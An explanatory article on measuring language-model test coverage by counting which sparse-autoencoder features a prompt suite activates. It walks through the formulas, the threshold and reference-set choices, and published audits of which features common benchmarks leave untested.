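# Counting Activated Sparse-Autoencoder Features as Test Coverage for Language Models

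## What are test coverage and sparse-autoencoder features?

Feature coverage measures how much of a language model's inner workings a set of test prompts activates. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, and it is the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers test these models on collections of prompts, called test suites here. Some are public benchmarks with scored answers, and others come from red teams, people who try to provoke harmful output. A suite of ten thousand prompts may test much the same thing ten thousand times, and nobody can tell this from its size. Feature coverage aims to find what a suite leaves out. It borrows the idea of coverage from software testing and counts using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned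 set.

### Coverage in ordinary software

Programmers measure coverage to learn which parts of a program their tests never ran. Take a function of five lines that prices a parcel, with a surcharge of 10 for express delivery:

```
def price(weight, express):
    cost = 5 + 2 * weight
    if express:
        cost = cost - 10
    return cost
```

The fourth line subtracts the surcharge instead of adding it. Suppose the tests price three parcels, all sent by ordinary post. Every test passes, but only four of the five lines run, so line coverage is 80 per cent and a coverage tool will mark the fourth line as unreached. If a programmer then adds a test with a 10 kg express parcel, the code returns 15 instead of the correct price, 35.

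She notices only if her test compares the result with the right price. A test that only checks that the price is positive would also run the fourth line, raise coverage to 100 per cent, and pass. So coverage can show that the tests never ran some piece of code, but not that the code they ran is correct. It also can't reveal that the programmer forgot to write some code. If the firm refuses parcels over 20 kg and the function doesn't check for this, coverage can still be 100 per cent, because the missing check has no lines to count.

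A coverage criterion is any rule that lists the items a test suite should exercise, such as lines or branches, and reports the share it did exercise. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) set out what such a rule needs: adding a test must never lower the coverage, the order of the tests must not matter, and the coverage value must have a known upper limit so that testers can tell when to stop. They note that even in ordinary software, 100 per cent coverage is rarely practical, because some items are impossible to reach or not worth the effort to reach. They also stress that coverage differs from the ability to reveal faults, since a suite of only edge cases may catch many faults and cover little.

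### Neuron coverage

Counting the lines of code that a test runs is of little use for a neural network, because the code is a short routine of multiplications that runs in full on almost any input. The network's behaviour depends on numerical weights set by training. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that, for most of the networks they tried, a single random input ran 100 per cent of the code. The same input activated fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons. A neuron is a basic unit of a network that adds up weighted inputs and outputs one number, its activation.

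Pei and colleagues therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output passes a threshold on at least one test input. Their tool altered images both to activate idle neurons and to make similar networks disagree. It found thousands of errors, including a driving network that steered into a guardrail when the road scene was slightly darker. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that such errors were more likely found through the adversarial search, the deliberate hunt for inputs that fool the network, than through the pursuit of coverage. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) pointed to experiments in which 25 random inputs reached close to 100 per cent coverage, so high coverage is easy to achieve. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues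 generated 2,095 suites of altered images for eight networks, varying how strongly the search favoured higher coverage, and counted each alteration that made a network err as a defect. Of their 64 correlations between neuron coverage and defects, 2 were strong and positive and 33 were negative. The average success rate of the alterations fell from 65 per cent when the search ignored coverage to 35 per cent when it favoured coverage most strongly, though some of that fall was likely anyway because the search now had two aims. Coverage also depended heavily on the threshold. On the original images, it averaged 86 per cent at a threshold of 0 and 1.2 per cent at 0.75. Harel-Canada and colleagues warned against making coverage the goal when generating tests, but did not call it useless.

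### Why single neurons respond to unrelated things

Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubted that a neuron is the right unit to count, because many neurons respond to a mixture of very different concepts (cats, foxes and cars in their example). This objection leads to SAEs, because neurons in language models also mix concepts. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. A test suite with plenty of English dialogue but no Korean would cover that neuron, so the tester would not learn that Korean was missing.

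The leading explanation is called superposition. A layer of *n* neurons outputs *n* numbers, which form a vector, an arrow in *n*-dimensional space. Under this explanation, the model represents a concept as a direction in that space, which need not line up with any one neuron. At most *n* directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially with *n*. A model can therefore store more concepts than it has neurons, with some interference between them. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that, by the pigeonhole principle, the concepts then cannot each have their own neuron.

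In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed this in a small network. They trained it to pass five input properties of unequal importance through a two-dimensional space. When the properties were nearly always present, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each property was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

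Neighbouring spokes of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so one property at strength 1 also registers as about 0.3 of each neighbour. This interference does little harm as long as the neighbours are rarely present at the same time, which is why sparsity matters so much. The pentagon also shows where mixed neurons come from. If one spoke lies along the first axis, and that axis is a neuron, the neuron responds fully to that spoke's property and weakly to two unrelated ones.

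It is less certain how far this applies to large models; Elhage and colleagues themselves call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that rare concepts are the natural candidates for superposition because they seldom interfere with one another. A test suite is also most likely to lack these concepts, which suggests that neuron counts would be least informative where a tester needs them.

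### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the model stores concepts as directions, one can go looking for the directions. Researchers run a large body of text through the model and record, at one chosen layer, the activation vector for every token (a word or a piece of one). They then train an SAE to copy these vectors under a handicap: it may use only a few ingredients for each. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. For an activation vector $z$ of $d$ numbers,

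$$h = \sigma(z W_{enc} + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat z = h W_{dec} + b_{dec}$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder. It multiplies $z$ by a matrix, adds a bias, and applies a function $\sigma$, often the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The result $h$ has $m$ numbers, most of them zero. The right-hand equation is the decoder. Each row of $W_{dec}$ is a direction in the model's activation space, and the decoder adds these directions up, each in the amount that $h$ gives, to produce the copy $\hat z$. A feature is one such direction together with its activation value, and the dictionary is the full set of $m$ features. (Some papers call a feature a "latent" or a "concept".)

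Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to make a single quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L = \lVert z - \hat z \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The left term is the squared error of the copy. The right term adds up the activation values in $h$ and multiplies the sum by $\alpha$, a number the researchers choose. Without this penalty, the SAE could copy its input well without separating it into distinct features. A larger $\alpha$ leaves fewer features active but makes the copy less accurate. Some designs instead keep only the *k* largest values and set the rest to zero.

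The dictionary is much larger than the vector it describes, as superposition would require. In *Towards monosemanticity*, Anthropic decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) used larger SAEs, with over 16,000 features for Google's small Gemma 2 model and over 45,000 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

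A made-up case with two numbers and three features shows the arithmetic. Say the token is "simmer" and its activation vector is (−1.1, 1.8). Leave the biases at zero and let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder. Each feature's direction is multiplied with the vector, number by number, and the products summed:

| Feature | Direction | Sum of products | Activation value after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
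| French text | (1, 0) | −1.1 | 0 |
| Cooking | (−0.6, 0.8) | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Legal language | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.78 | 0 |

Only the cooking feature is active. The decoder returns 2.1 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−1.26, 1.68), which misses the original by 0.16 and 0.12, a squared error of 0.04. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the penalty is 0.42 and the loss is 0.46. Activations of 2.25 for cooking and 0.25 for French would reproduce the original (−1.1, 1.8) exactly, but the penalty would be 0.50, so cooking alone gives the lower loss. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, the exact copy has the lower loss (0.125 against 0.145), and the French feature is also slightly active on "simmer". Which features are active on a text therefore depends partly on a setting of the SAE as well as on the model. Testers also choose an activation threshold, above which a feature counts as active. With a threshold of 1, this token activates the cooking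 feature.

### Labels and dead features

Training an SAE yields numbered directions, and names like "cooking" are added afterwards. Researchers usually search a large corpus for the texts that activate a feature most strongly, then have a language model write a short description of what those texts share, called the feature label. Because the texts contain a lot of irrelevant wording, some researchers first trim each one to the smallest part that keeps at least half of the activation. Another method uses the model's output to identify which words the feature's direction makes more likely. Shu and colleagues show a feature for which the two methods agree. A passage about cooking starch activates it strongly, and its direction makes "food", "Food" and "foods" more likely.

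To score a label, researchers give it to a second language model along with a shuffled set of texts, only some of which activate the feature. The model predicts which texts activate it, and the label scores higher the more often these predictions are correct. In a stricter version, the model predicts the activation value at each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

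Even a label that fits the texts that activate a feature most strongly may poorly describe those that activate it weakly, and a tester with a low threshold counts those too. Labels can also mislead about the kind of input a feature responds to. Bohacek and colleagues found a feature labelled "Image contrast adjustments in photo editing and computer vision" in Llama 3.1 8B, a model that handles only text. The texts that activated it were image-editing metadata, Photoshop scripts and tutorials.

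Some features are dead, meaning that they stay at zero on every token of a large and varied corpus. Suppose that, early in training, the bias of the legal-language feature above drops to −10. For any vector of ordinary length, the encoder's sum is then negative, and the ReLU turns it into zero. A feature at zero adds nothing to the copy, so training does not correct it and it stays at zero. For this reason, Shu and colleagues include the firing frequency of features among the regular checks on an SAE.

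Dead features matter for coverage because they look the same as gaps in the test suite. They are the counterpart of unreachable code. No prompt is known to activate them, and a count over the whole dictionary can't reach 100 per cent while they remain in it. However, a feature can only be called dead relative to some corpus. A feature for Old Norse, for example, would seem dead if the corpus contained no Old Norse.

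### From inactive features to untested concepts

Suppose a feature stands for a concept the model itself uses, and the feature can activate but no prompt in the suite activates it. Then the suite has not tested what the model does with that concept, just as the ordinary parcels never tested the express surcharge. Bohacek and colleagues likewise argue that an inactive feature may mark a concept that the model represents but the benchmark fails to test. Others use the same inference to write new data. *Less is Enough* (2026) treats inactive features as missing and generates examples to activate them, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) counts coverage over a chosen set of safety-related features.

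This argument depends on the assumption that features are the model's own concepts, which later sections give reasons to doubt. Bohacek and colleagues also state that an active feature does not imply competence in the concept, and that the method cannot detect concepts missing from the dictionary.

SAE features at least partly answer the complaint that neurons are the wrong unit, but they don't address another objection from Harel-Canada and colleagues, which applies even if every neuron represents one clean concept. If a driving network has one neuron for vehicles and another for stop signs, a single picture containing both covers both neurons, so the test suite never has to show a stop sign on an empty road. With *n* units there are 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive units, but a test suite can activate every unit, whether neuron or feature, while covering very few of those patterns.

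## How is feature coverage calculated?

To calculate feature coverage, a tester runs each prompt through the model and records the activation vectors at a chosen layer. She passes each token's vector through the SAE's encoder, reduces each feature's values across the prompt's tokens to one value, and lists the features whose value exceeds the activation threshold. She then merges the lists from all the prompts and divides the number of features on the merged list by the number in the reference set. Every step involves a choice, and some choices change the result by tens of percentage points.

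### From a prompt to its active features

An SAE works only on the layer whose activations it was trained to reconstruct, so its publisher has usually already chosen the layer. Bohacek and colleagues used layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B because Goodfire, the company that made the SAE, had picked it. *Less is Enough* compares SAEs for layers 8, 16 and 24 of the same model. Reconstruction was least accurate at layer 8, and features from layer 16 worked better for detecting toxicity than features from layer 24. Later layers tend to represent more abstract properties of a text, so a test suite may well miss different things at layer 8 than at layer 24. It is still unclear how much the coverage figure depends on the layer, and Bohacek and colleagues leave testing this to future work. A tester could also count features from several layers together, but each layer has its own dictionary, so a concept present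 in five layers would probably be counted five times.

The design of the SAE limits how many features a prompt can activate. The SAE in *Less is Enough* has 65,536 features and keeps only the 20 largest values for each token. A prompt of 178 tokens, the average length in its training data, can activate at most 3,560 features, or about 5 per cent of the dictionary. An SAE that keeps 40 values doubles this limit, so measuring the same suite with another SAE for the same layer can give a different coverage figure.

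The tester must also decide which tokens to count. Chat models wrap every prompt in a fixed template with a system message and role markers, so features that respond to the template would be active for any test suite. *Less is Enough* skips the opening part of the template for this reason.

It is harder to decide whether to include the model's answer. Bohacek and colleagues encode only the input text for ordinary benchmarks. For Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two models, they also encode the answers, because these can introduce concepts that aren't in the prompt. This probably matters most for features about the model's own conduct. A feature for politely declining a request may activate only while the model writes the refusal. A count over prompts alone would then list that feature as missing, even if the model refused a hundred prompts in the suite. But models usually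 generate text partly at random, so a count that includes answers can change from one run to the next.

The SAE features can come from a different model than the one under test. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) pass texts from any source through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and use its SAE to describe them. This is convenient when the tested model has no SAE. But a feature that no prompt activates then corresponds to a concept in the reader model, which the tested model may not represent in the same way.

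### Maximum or mean, and how high a threshold

After encoding, each feature has one value per token. Here is a made-up prompt of four tokens, "Please sauté the beans", with three features:

| Feature | Please | sauté | the | beans | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| French text | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Legal language | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

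With a threshold of 1, cooking is active under the maximum, but no feature is active under the mean. With a threshold of 0, cooking and French are active under both rules. The two rules always agree at 0, because activation values are never negative, so the mean is above zero exactly when at least one token's value is. The choice between maximum and mean therefore matters only when the threshold is above 0 or when the tester keeps the graded values.

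The two rules treat long prompts very differently. Suppose the same four words stand at the end of a 100-token email that has nothing else to do with food. The maximum for cooking is still 2.0, while the mean falls to 0.036. With the maximum, long prompts cover more features because they contain more tokens. Bohacek and colleagues use the mean so that long items don't dominate their statistics. But a mean can hide a single important word, and in a test for harmful behaviour the dangerous part of a prompt may be only a few tokens long. *Less is Enough* uses the maximum, as do Jiang and colleagues.

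There is no standard threshold for counting a feature as active. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) adds up each feature's values over the tokens and counts the feature as active if the sum is above zero. Classifiers trained on these yes-or-no values did better than classifiers trained on the model's own activation vectors or on word counts, so a list of active features keeps a good deal of information about a text. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) includes a similar experiment that takes each feature's maximum over the tokens and uses a threshold of 1.

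The difference between 0 and 1 is large. The table shows what share of the missing features the texts generated in *Less is Enough* activated at three thresholds:

| Task | Threshold 0 | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | 81.8% | 45.8% | 40.7% |
| Reward modelling (scoring answers by human preference) | 87.8% | 52.2% | 42.0% |
| Instruction following | 91.4% | 61.6% | 52.9% |

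Most of the drop in coverage comes between thresholds of 0 and 1, which means many of the features counted as covered at 0 were only weakly active. A threshold of 0 is generous, but a higher one treats features unevenly because they differ in how strongly they activate. A threshold of 1 would be strict for a feature that never exceeds 1.5 and lenient for one that often reaches 40.

Raising the threshold never increases the number of covered features, but it can raise the percentage. This can happen when the reference set is the features that a corpus activates, because the same threshold applies to the corpus. Suppose that at a threshold of 0 the corpus activates 100 features and the suite activates 80 of them, and that at a threshold of 1 the corpus activates 50 and the suite activates 45 of them. Coverage rises from 80 to 90 per cent. Similarly, *Less is Enough* reports that the number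 of missing features hardly changed between thresholds of 1 and 2, because the stricter threshold applied to both the reference data and the data being measured.

When the lists are merged, a feature counts as covered if at least one prompt in the suite activates it. Activating the same feature again doesn't increase coverage, but a single stray token is enough to cover a feature. To guard against this when comparing two datasets, Jiang and colleagues count a text as activating a feature only if more than one token in the text activates that feature.

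### Dividing by the reference set

For example, a dictionary has eight features, and a test suite activates features 1 to 4. Features 7 and 8 are dead, and features 3, 5 and 6 concern harm.

| Reference set | Features in it | Features covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dictionary | 1 to 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4/8 = 50% |
| Live features (all except the dead ones) | 1 to 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4/6 = 67% |
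| Harm-related features | 3, 5, 6 | 3 | 1/3 = 33% |

All three figures are correct for the same suite. A red team that reported 67 per cent would make the suite look better than it is, because the tests miss two of the three features they most need to cover.

Removing dead features requires a definition of "dead". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests a cut-off at an activation rate of 0.01 per cent, to be adapted to the setting. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) checks whether a feature has activated at least once in the last ten million tokens. A feature that activates on one token in 100,000 is dead under a cut-off of 0.01 per cent of tokens, but it would activate about 100 times in ten million tokens. A suite of 1,000 prompts with 150 tokens each could easily activate it, in which case the 0.01 per cent cut-off would remove a feature that the suite covers.

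The share of dead features also varies widely between SAEs. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports figures for layer 7 of Llama 3.1 8B. In SAEs trained on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to, 1.6 per cent of features were dead in a dictionary of 16,384 and 17.1 per cent in one of 65,536. For the output of the attention step, which moves information between tokens, the corresponding figures were 84.8 and 94.0 per cent. With the larger attention dictionary, no test suite could cover more than about 6 per cent of all features, however good its prompts.

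*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the same SAE design and training settings left almost no dead features in the language model GPT-2 but 72 per cent in AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure. It traces the difference to an offset that all of a model's activation vectors share. If the offset is large, features that point the same way activate on every input, and features that point the opposite way never activate. Always-active features also distort coverage, because any prompt covers them and they raise the figure regardless of what else the test suite contains. A careful tester would exclude them along with the dead ones.

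An SAE's developer may remove some features before releasing it. Goodfire removed about 30 per cent of the features, harmful and dead ones combined, from its SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, which Bohacek and colleagues use. Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crimes. A red team would want to know whether a test suite activates these harmful features, but can't find out from coverage measured with this SAE. Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features in Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, and suspect that the rest were also removed. Goodfire says it removed 3.5 per cent of that SAE's features, which would explain only part of the gap. In the SAE's model card, Goodfire invites safety researchers to ask for access to the removed features.

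The relevant features must also be identified, and because there are tens of thousands of them, a language model usually does this by reading their labels. Bohacek and colleagues had a language model judge each feature of the Llama dictionary against each benchmark. It marked between 4.9 and 34.5 per cent of the features as relevant, depending on the benchmark. They still report their main results over the full dictionary because a filter would introduce its own bias, and they accept that this leaves low-quality and near-duplicate features in the count.

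*Less is Enough*, by contrast, filters features for relevance first. Two people checked a sample of the features judged relevant to toxicity, and both confirmed 84 per cent of them. Errors in filtering affect the list of missing features. When a random 20 per cent of the relevance judgements were flipped, only 67 per cent of the features on either the old or the new list appeared on both. A safety suite probably needs a relevance filter, but the coverage percentage then depends on the judge as well as on the prompts.

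### Two published formulas

Feature Activation Coverage (FAC), the measure in *Less is Enough*, is a yes-or-no count. It was made for training data, but it works in the same way for a test suite. Let $g_i(x)$ be the maximum activation of feature $i$ over the tokens of text $x$, and let $\delta$ be the threshold. From the features judged relevant to the task, one collects the set $F(P)$ of those with $g_i(x) > \delta$ for at least one text in a reference corpus, and the set $F(Q)$ of those with $g_i(x) > \delta$ for at least one text in the suite. Then

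$$\text{FAC} = \frac{|F(Q)|}{|F(P)|}$$

and the missing features are those in $F(P)$ but not in $F(Q)$. For toxicity detection, the corpus consisted of 8,637 examples from a public collection of conversations, some of them written by red teams. The corpus takes care of dead features, since a feature that never activates can't enter $F(P)$. It also hides any gap that the corpus and the suite have in common.

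As printed, the formula does not restrict $F(Q)$ to features that the corpus activates. If the corpus activates features 1 to 4 and the suite activates 1, 2, 5 and 6, FAC is 4/4, or 100 per cent, although the suite misses features 3 and 4. A suite could also score above 100 per cent. Counting only the features in both sets fixes this flaw and gives 50 per cent in the example.

The percentages that *Less is Enough* reports also seem to be shares of the features that were missing before the new texts were written, rather than of all relevant features. The toxicity figure at a threshold of 0 is 81.78 per cent, which matches 175 of the 214 missing features. The figures for reward modelling likewise match whole numbers out of 312 missing features. The two measures can differ greatly. If a dataset covers 900 of 1,000 features and then gains half of the missing 100, it has 95 per cent coverage by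 the formula but has filled 50 per cent of its gaps.

Bohacek and colleagues use a graded score instead, which they call Competency Gaps. For feature $c$ and item $i$ of a benchmark, they average the activation $a_c$ over the item's tokens. They add these averages up over the benchmark $b$ and divide by what the average feature gets:

$$s_{c,i} = \frac{1}{|x_i|}\sum_j a_c(x_{i,j}), \qquad \chi_{b,c} = \frac{\sum_{i \in b} s_{c,i}}{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{c'}\sum_{i \in b} s_{c',i}}$$

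Here $|x_i|$ is the number of tokens in the item and $m$ is the size of the dictionary. A score of 1 means the feature is exactly as active as the benchmark's average feature. The score for a collection of benchmarks is the mean of $\chi_{b,c}$ over the benchmarks, so a small benchmark weighs as much as a large one. A feature counts as missing when this mean is below the stated cut-off of $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007.

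The two measures can give different results for the same feature. If a feature is barely active on one token of one prompt, FAC with a threshold of 0 counts it as covered, but its Competency Gaps score will often be low enough to make it missing. A feature with an activation of 0.5 on every token has a high Competency Gaps score, but FAC with a threshold of 1 counts it as missing.

The graded score also behaves differently when a suite grows. In this made-up benchmark, somebody adds cooking prompts that activate no other feature:

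| Feature | Sum before | Score before | Sum after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.6 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| French text | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Legal language | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score for French halves, although every French prompt is still there. This score therefore breaks the software-testing rule that a new test must never lower coverage, while a yes-or-no count against a fixed reference set meets it. The scores of all features in a benchmark also average 1 by construction, both before and after the addition. The graded score can therefore show which features a benchmark emphasizes, but its average cannot be used to rank benchmarks. Ranking them requires a yes-or-no figure, such as the share of features below the cut-off.

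FAC ignores how often and how strongly a feature activates. *Less is Enough* also tested versions weighted by frequency and by strength. On toxicity detection, the frequency-weighted version gave 79.4 per cent, the strength-weighted version 83.7 and the plain count 81.8. Classifiers trained with the three versions scored 61.7, 63.0 and 62.6 out of 100, respectively. The plain version's results varied by about 4 points between runs, so this comparison gives no reason to prefer any of the three.

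### How coverage grows with the number of prompts

A yes-or-no count has one property that makes many comparisons unfair: it rises with the size of the suite, even if the added prompts are no better than the old ones. The rise is easy to calculate when the prompts are independent draws from one source. Let $p_i$ be the chance that a single prompt activates feature $i$. The chance that a prompt fails to activate it is $1 - p_i$, and the chance that all $n$ prompts fail is $(1 - p_i)^n$. The suite therefore covers the feature with probability $1 - (1 - p_i)^n$. Expected coverage is the mean of this over the $m$ features in the reference set:

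$$E[\text{coverage}] = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(1 - (1 - p_i)^n\right)$$

This requires the prompts to be independent, but it holds even if some features tend to activate together, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

Suppose the reference set has 1,000 features. Of these, 500 are common, with *p* = 0.1, another 300 are uncommon, with *p* = 0.01, and 200 are rare, with *p* = 0.0001. The table gives the expected number of covered features in each group:

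| Prompts | Common (of 500) | Uncommon (of 300) | Rare (of 200) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 5% |
| 10 | 326 | 29 | 0 | 35% |
| 100 | 500 | 190 | 2 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 300 | 19 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 300 | 126 | 93% |

The first 100 prompts activate almost all the common features, and by 1,000 prompts almost all the uncommon ones have been activated too. After that, coverage rises slowly because nearly all the remaining features are rare. A 95 per cent chance of activating a given feature requires 29 prompts if it is common, 299 if it is uncommon and almost 30,000 if it is rare. A suite with 82 per cent coverage still misses about 181 of the 200 rare features. If the features that matter for safety are mostly rare in the source of the prompts, overall coverage is a poor measure of how many of them the suite activates. Activating them with more prompts from the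 same source would take a very large number of prompts, which is the practical case for writing prompts that target missing features.

Suites must therefore be compared at equal size. Suppose one team reports 69 per cent coverage with 100 prompts and another reports 75 per cent with 1,000. If the first team's source is the one in the table, another 900 prompts from it would have raised its coverage to about 82 per cent, above the second team's figure. The fair procedure is to draw many random subsets of 100 prompts from the larger suite and compare their average coverage with the 69 per cent. If the measure uses the maximum over tokens, the subsets should also match the smaller suite in prompt length, because longer prompts have a higher *p* for almost every feature.

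Real prompts are seldom independent. A suite of 1,000 prompts might consist of 100 originals and nine close paraphrases of each. If the paraphrases activate the same features as the originals, the suite's expected coverage is 69 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for 1,000 independent prompts. The measure ought to detect this shortfall, which is visible only when the suite is compared with others of the same size.

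The reference corpus is also a sample, so it too can miss rare features. A feature with *p* = 0.0001 has a 42 per cent chance of never appearing in 8,637 independent texts, the size of the toxicity corpus in *Less is Enough*. The reference set would then omit that feature, and any suite's coverage would look higher than it is.

### What a coverage figure must state

Since all these choices affect the result, a percentage means little unless the tester also reports:

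- the model that read the prompts, and the SAE with its layer and dictionary size;
- which tokens counted (template, prompt, answer), and whether she took their maximum or mean;
- the activation threshold;
- the number of features in the reference set, and how she excluded dead or irrelevant ones;
- the number of prompts and their typical length, preferably with the coverage of smaller random subsets.

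A usable statement, with invented numbers, might be: "Our 1,000 prompts, 150 tokens long on average, activate 61 per cent of 2,400 harm-related features in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. The SAE has 65,536 features. We counted a feature as active if its maximum activation over the prompt tokens, excluding the template, passed a threshold of 1. A language model judged from the feature labels which features were harm-related, and we kept only those that a corpus of 50,000 conversations activates at the same threshold. Random subsets of 100 prompts cover 38 per cent."

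## Which features do existing benchmarks leave untested?

Most benchmarks, used alone, leave a large share of a model's features inactive. Bohacek and colleagues audited ten benchmarks with Llama 3.1 8B, and nine missed at least 30 per cent of its features. Together, the ten missed only 314 features. The least covered features concerned the limits of role-play and talk about the assistant itself. Many of these gaps are harmless, and some of the striking ones may exist only because the audit included the benchmarks' questions but not the answers.

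The ten benchmarks test factual accuracy (Natural Questions, Vectara), mathematics (GSM8K, MATH), reasoning (AGIEval, LogicBench, SocialIQA, WinoGrande) and social bias (BBQ, CrowS-Pairs). None is a red-teaming collection, so the audit does not show what red teams leave out. The 2025 version of the study covered two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. For the 2026 revision, which is on the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML, Bohacek and colleagues added three more: Mistral 7B, Qwen3-4B and a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason step by step. For Qwen they used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output instead of copying its activations. They also ran Qwen on five more benchmarks, including SWE-Bench (repairing real software) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects).

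### What all ten benchmarks miss

Most features had low coverage scores, and a few scored very high. The best-covered features mainly concerned sports news, especially football, and the start of conversations. A feature that marks a new conversation is probably active on almost any prompt, and Gemma's best-covered features also include one for the start of a document. Bohacek and colleagues also conclude that benchmarks overemphasize authority and instruction-following, but the examples they print of the best-covered features don't show this.

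Features for keeping professional boundaries in role-play and for discussing the user's messages ranked lowest. The 314 missing features include "The assistant explaining why it needs more information" and one for regulatory compliance.

Bohacek and colleagues report that these 314 features are 1 per cent of the dictionary. Goodfire's SAE nominally has 65,536 features, of which 314 would be 0.5 per cent. But Goodfire removed some before release, and Bohacek and colleagues list 45,199 labelled features, so the share is more likely 0.7 per cent. They also describe Llama's dictionary as 2.8 times the size of Gemma's, which is consistent with the ratio of 45,199 to 16,104.

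The count also depends on the cut-off for the mean coverage score, which the study gives as $e^{-5}$, or about 0.0067. A feature that scores 0.05 on one benchmark and 0 on the other nine has a mean of 0.005, so it counts as missing even though one benchmark activates it. The printed value may be a typo for 1e-5, programming notation for 0.00001. If so, that feature would count as covered, and the 314 missing features would be almost completely inactive. The two values differ by a factor of more than 600, so anyone repeating the audit would need to check the cut-off in the published code.

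A single broad benchmark can also reduce the number of untested features. In Vectara, models summarize documents, which probably cover more topics than short exam questions do. Vectara is the only benchmark that missed less than 30 per cent of the features, and without it the suite might well miss many more than 314.

Bohacek and colleagues found substantial overlap between benchmarks, so the other nine are not simply complementary. *Qwen-Scope* uses the same kind of data to look for such overlap. It treats the set of features that a benchmark activates as a fingerprint, and calls two benchmarks similar if their sets largely coincide. It also looks for redundancy within a benchmark. If the first few hundred questions already activate nearly all the features that the full set does, a smaller sample might rank models in the same order. Looking for redundancy is different from looking for gaps,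 because a benchmark with no redundancy can still omit an important topic.

### Gaps that come from the method

Bohacek and colleagues give three examples of features missing from the suite. Two of them describe text the assistant writes, in which it explains its limitations or why it needs more information. The main runs left out the answers, so the benchmarks may well exercise these features without the audit detecting it.

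The audit of Chatbot Arena included the answers, and a feature for rejecting inappropriate requests was still among the worst covered. Leaving out the answers is therefore probably not the whole explanation for the poor coverage of refusals. But this is only a partial check, because Arena prompts differ from benchmark prompts, and nobody has yet shown what the ten benchmarks would cover with the answers included.

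The untested features also vary with the dictionary. Gemma's include repeated characters, programming syntax and academic citations, and the DeepSeek model's include the word "opinion" and its derivatives. These examples do not repeat the finding about the assistant, probably because the dictionaries divide text differently. Many of Llama's labels start with "The assistant", whereas Gemma's mostly describe kinds of phrases.

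### How many of the gaps matter

GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, does not need to activate the features for Japanese grammar in Llama's dictionary. Bohacek and colleagues used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge which features were relevant to each benchmark. They gave it the feature labels 20 at a time, along with a definition of the benchmark. A feature was relevant if its activation would plausibly help or hurt accuracy.

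| Benchmark | Relevant share, Llama | Relevant share, Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Vectara | 34.5% | 44.3% |
| AGIEval | 33.0% | 48.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 53.1% |
| SocialIQA | 20.9% | 22.6% |
| LogicBench | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| BBQ | 14.2% | 19.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 11.9% | 15.1% |
| MATH | 11.2% | 13.6% |
| GSM8K | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| WinoGrande | 4.9% | 8.2% |

These shares show that most of the features the narrow benchmarks miss are irrelevant to them. WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to, has 2,232 relevant features in Llama's dictionary and misses at least 13,560 features overall. Even if it missed every relevant feature, 84 per cent or more of the missing features would be irrelevant. By the same calculation, more than half of the features missed by GSM8K, MATH, CrowS-Pairs and BBQ are irrelevant. The calculation is inconclusive for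 AGIEval and Natural Questions, whose relevant features make up more than 30 per cent of the dictionary. A benchmark's author needs the number of features that are both relevant and missing. The relevance tables don't include it, but anyone could compute it from the released labels.

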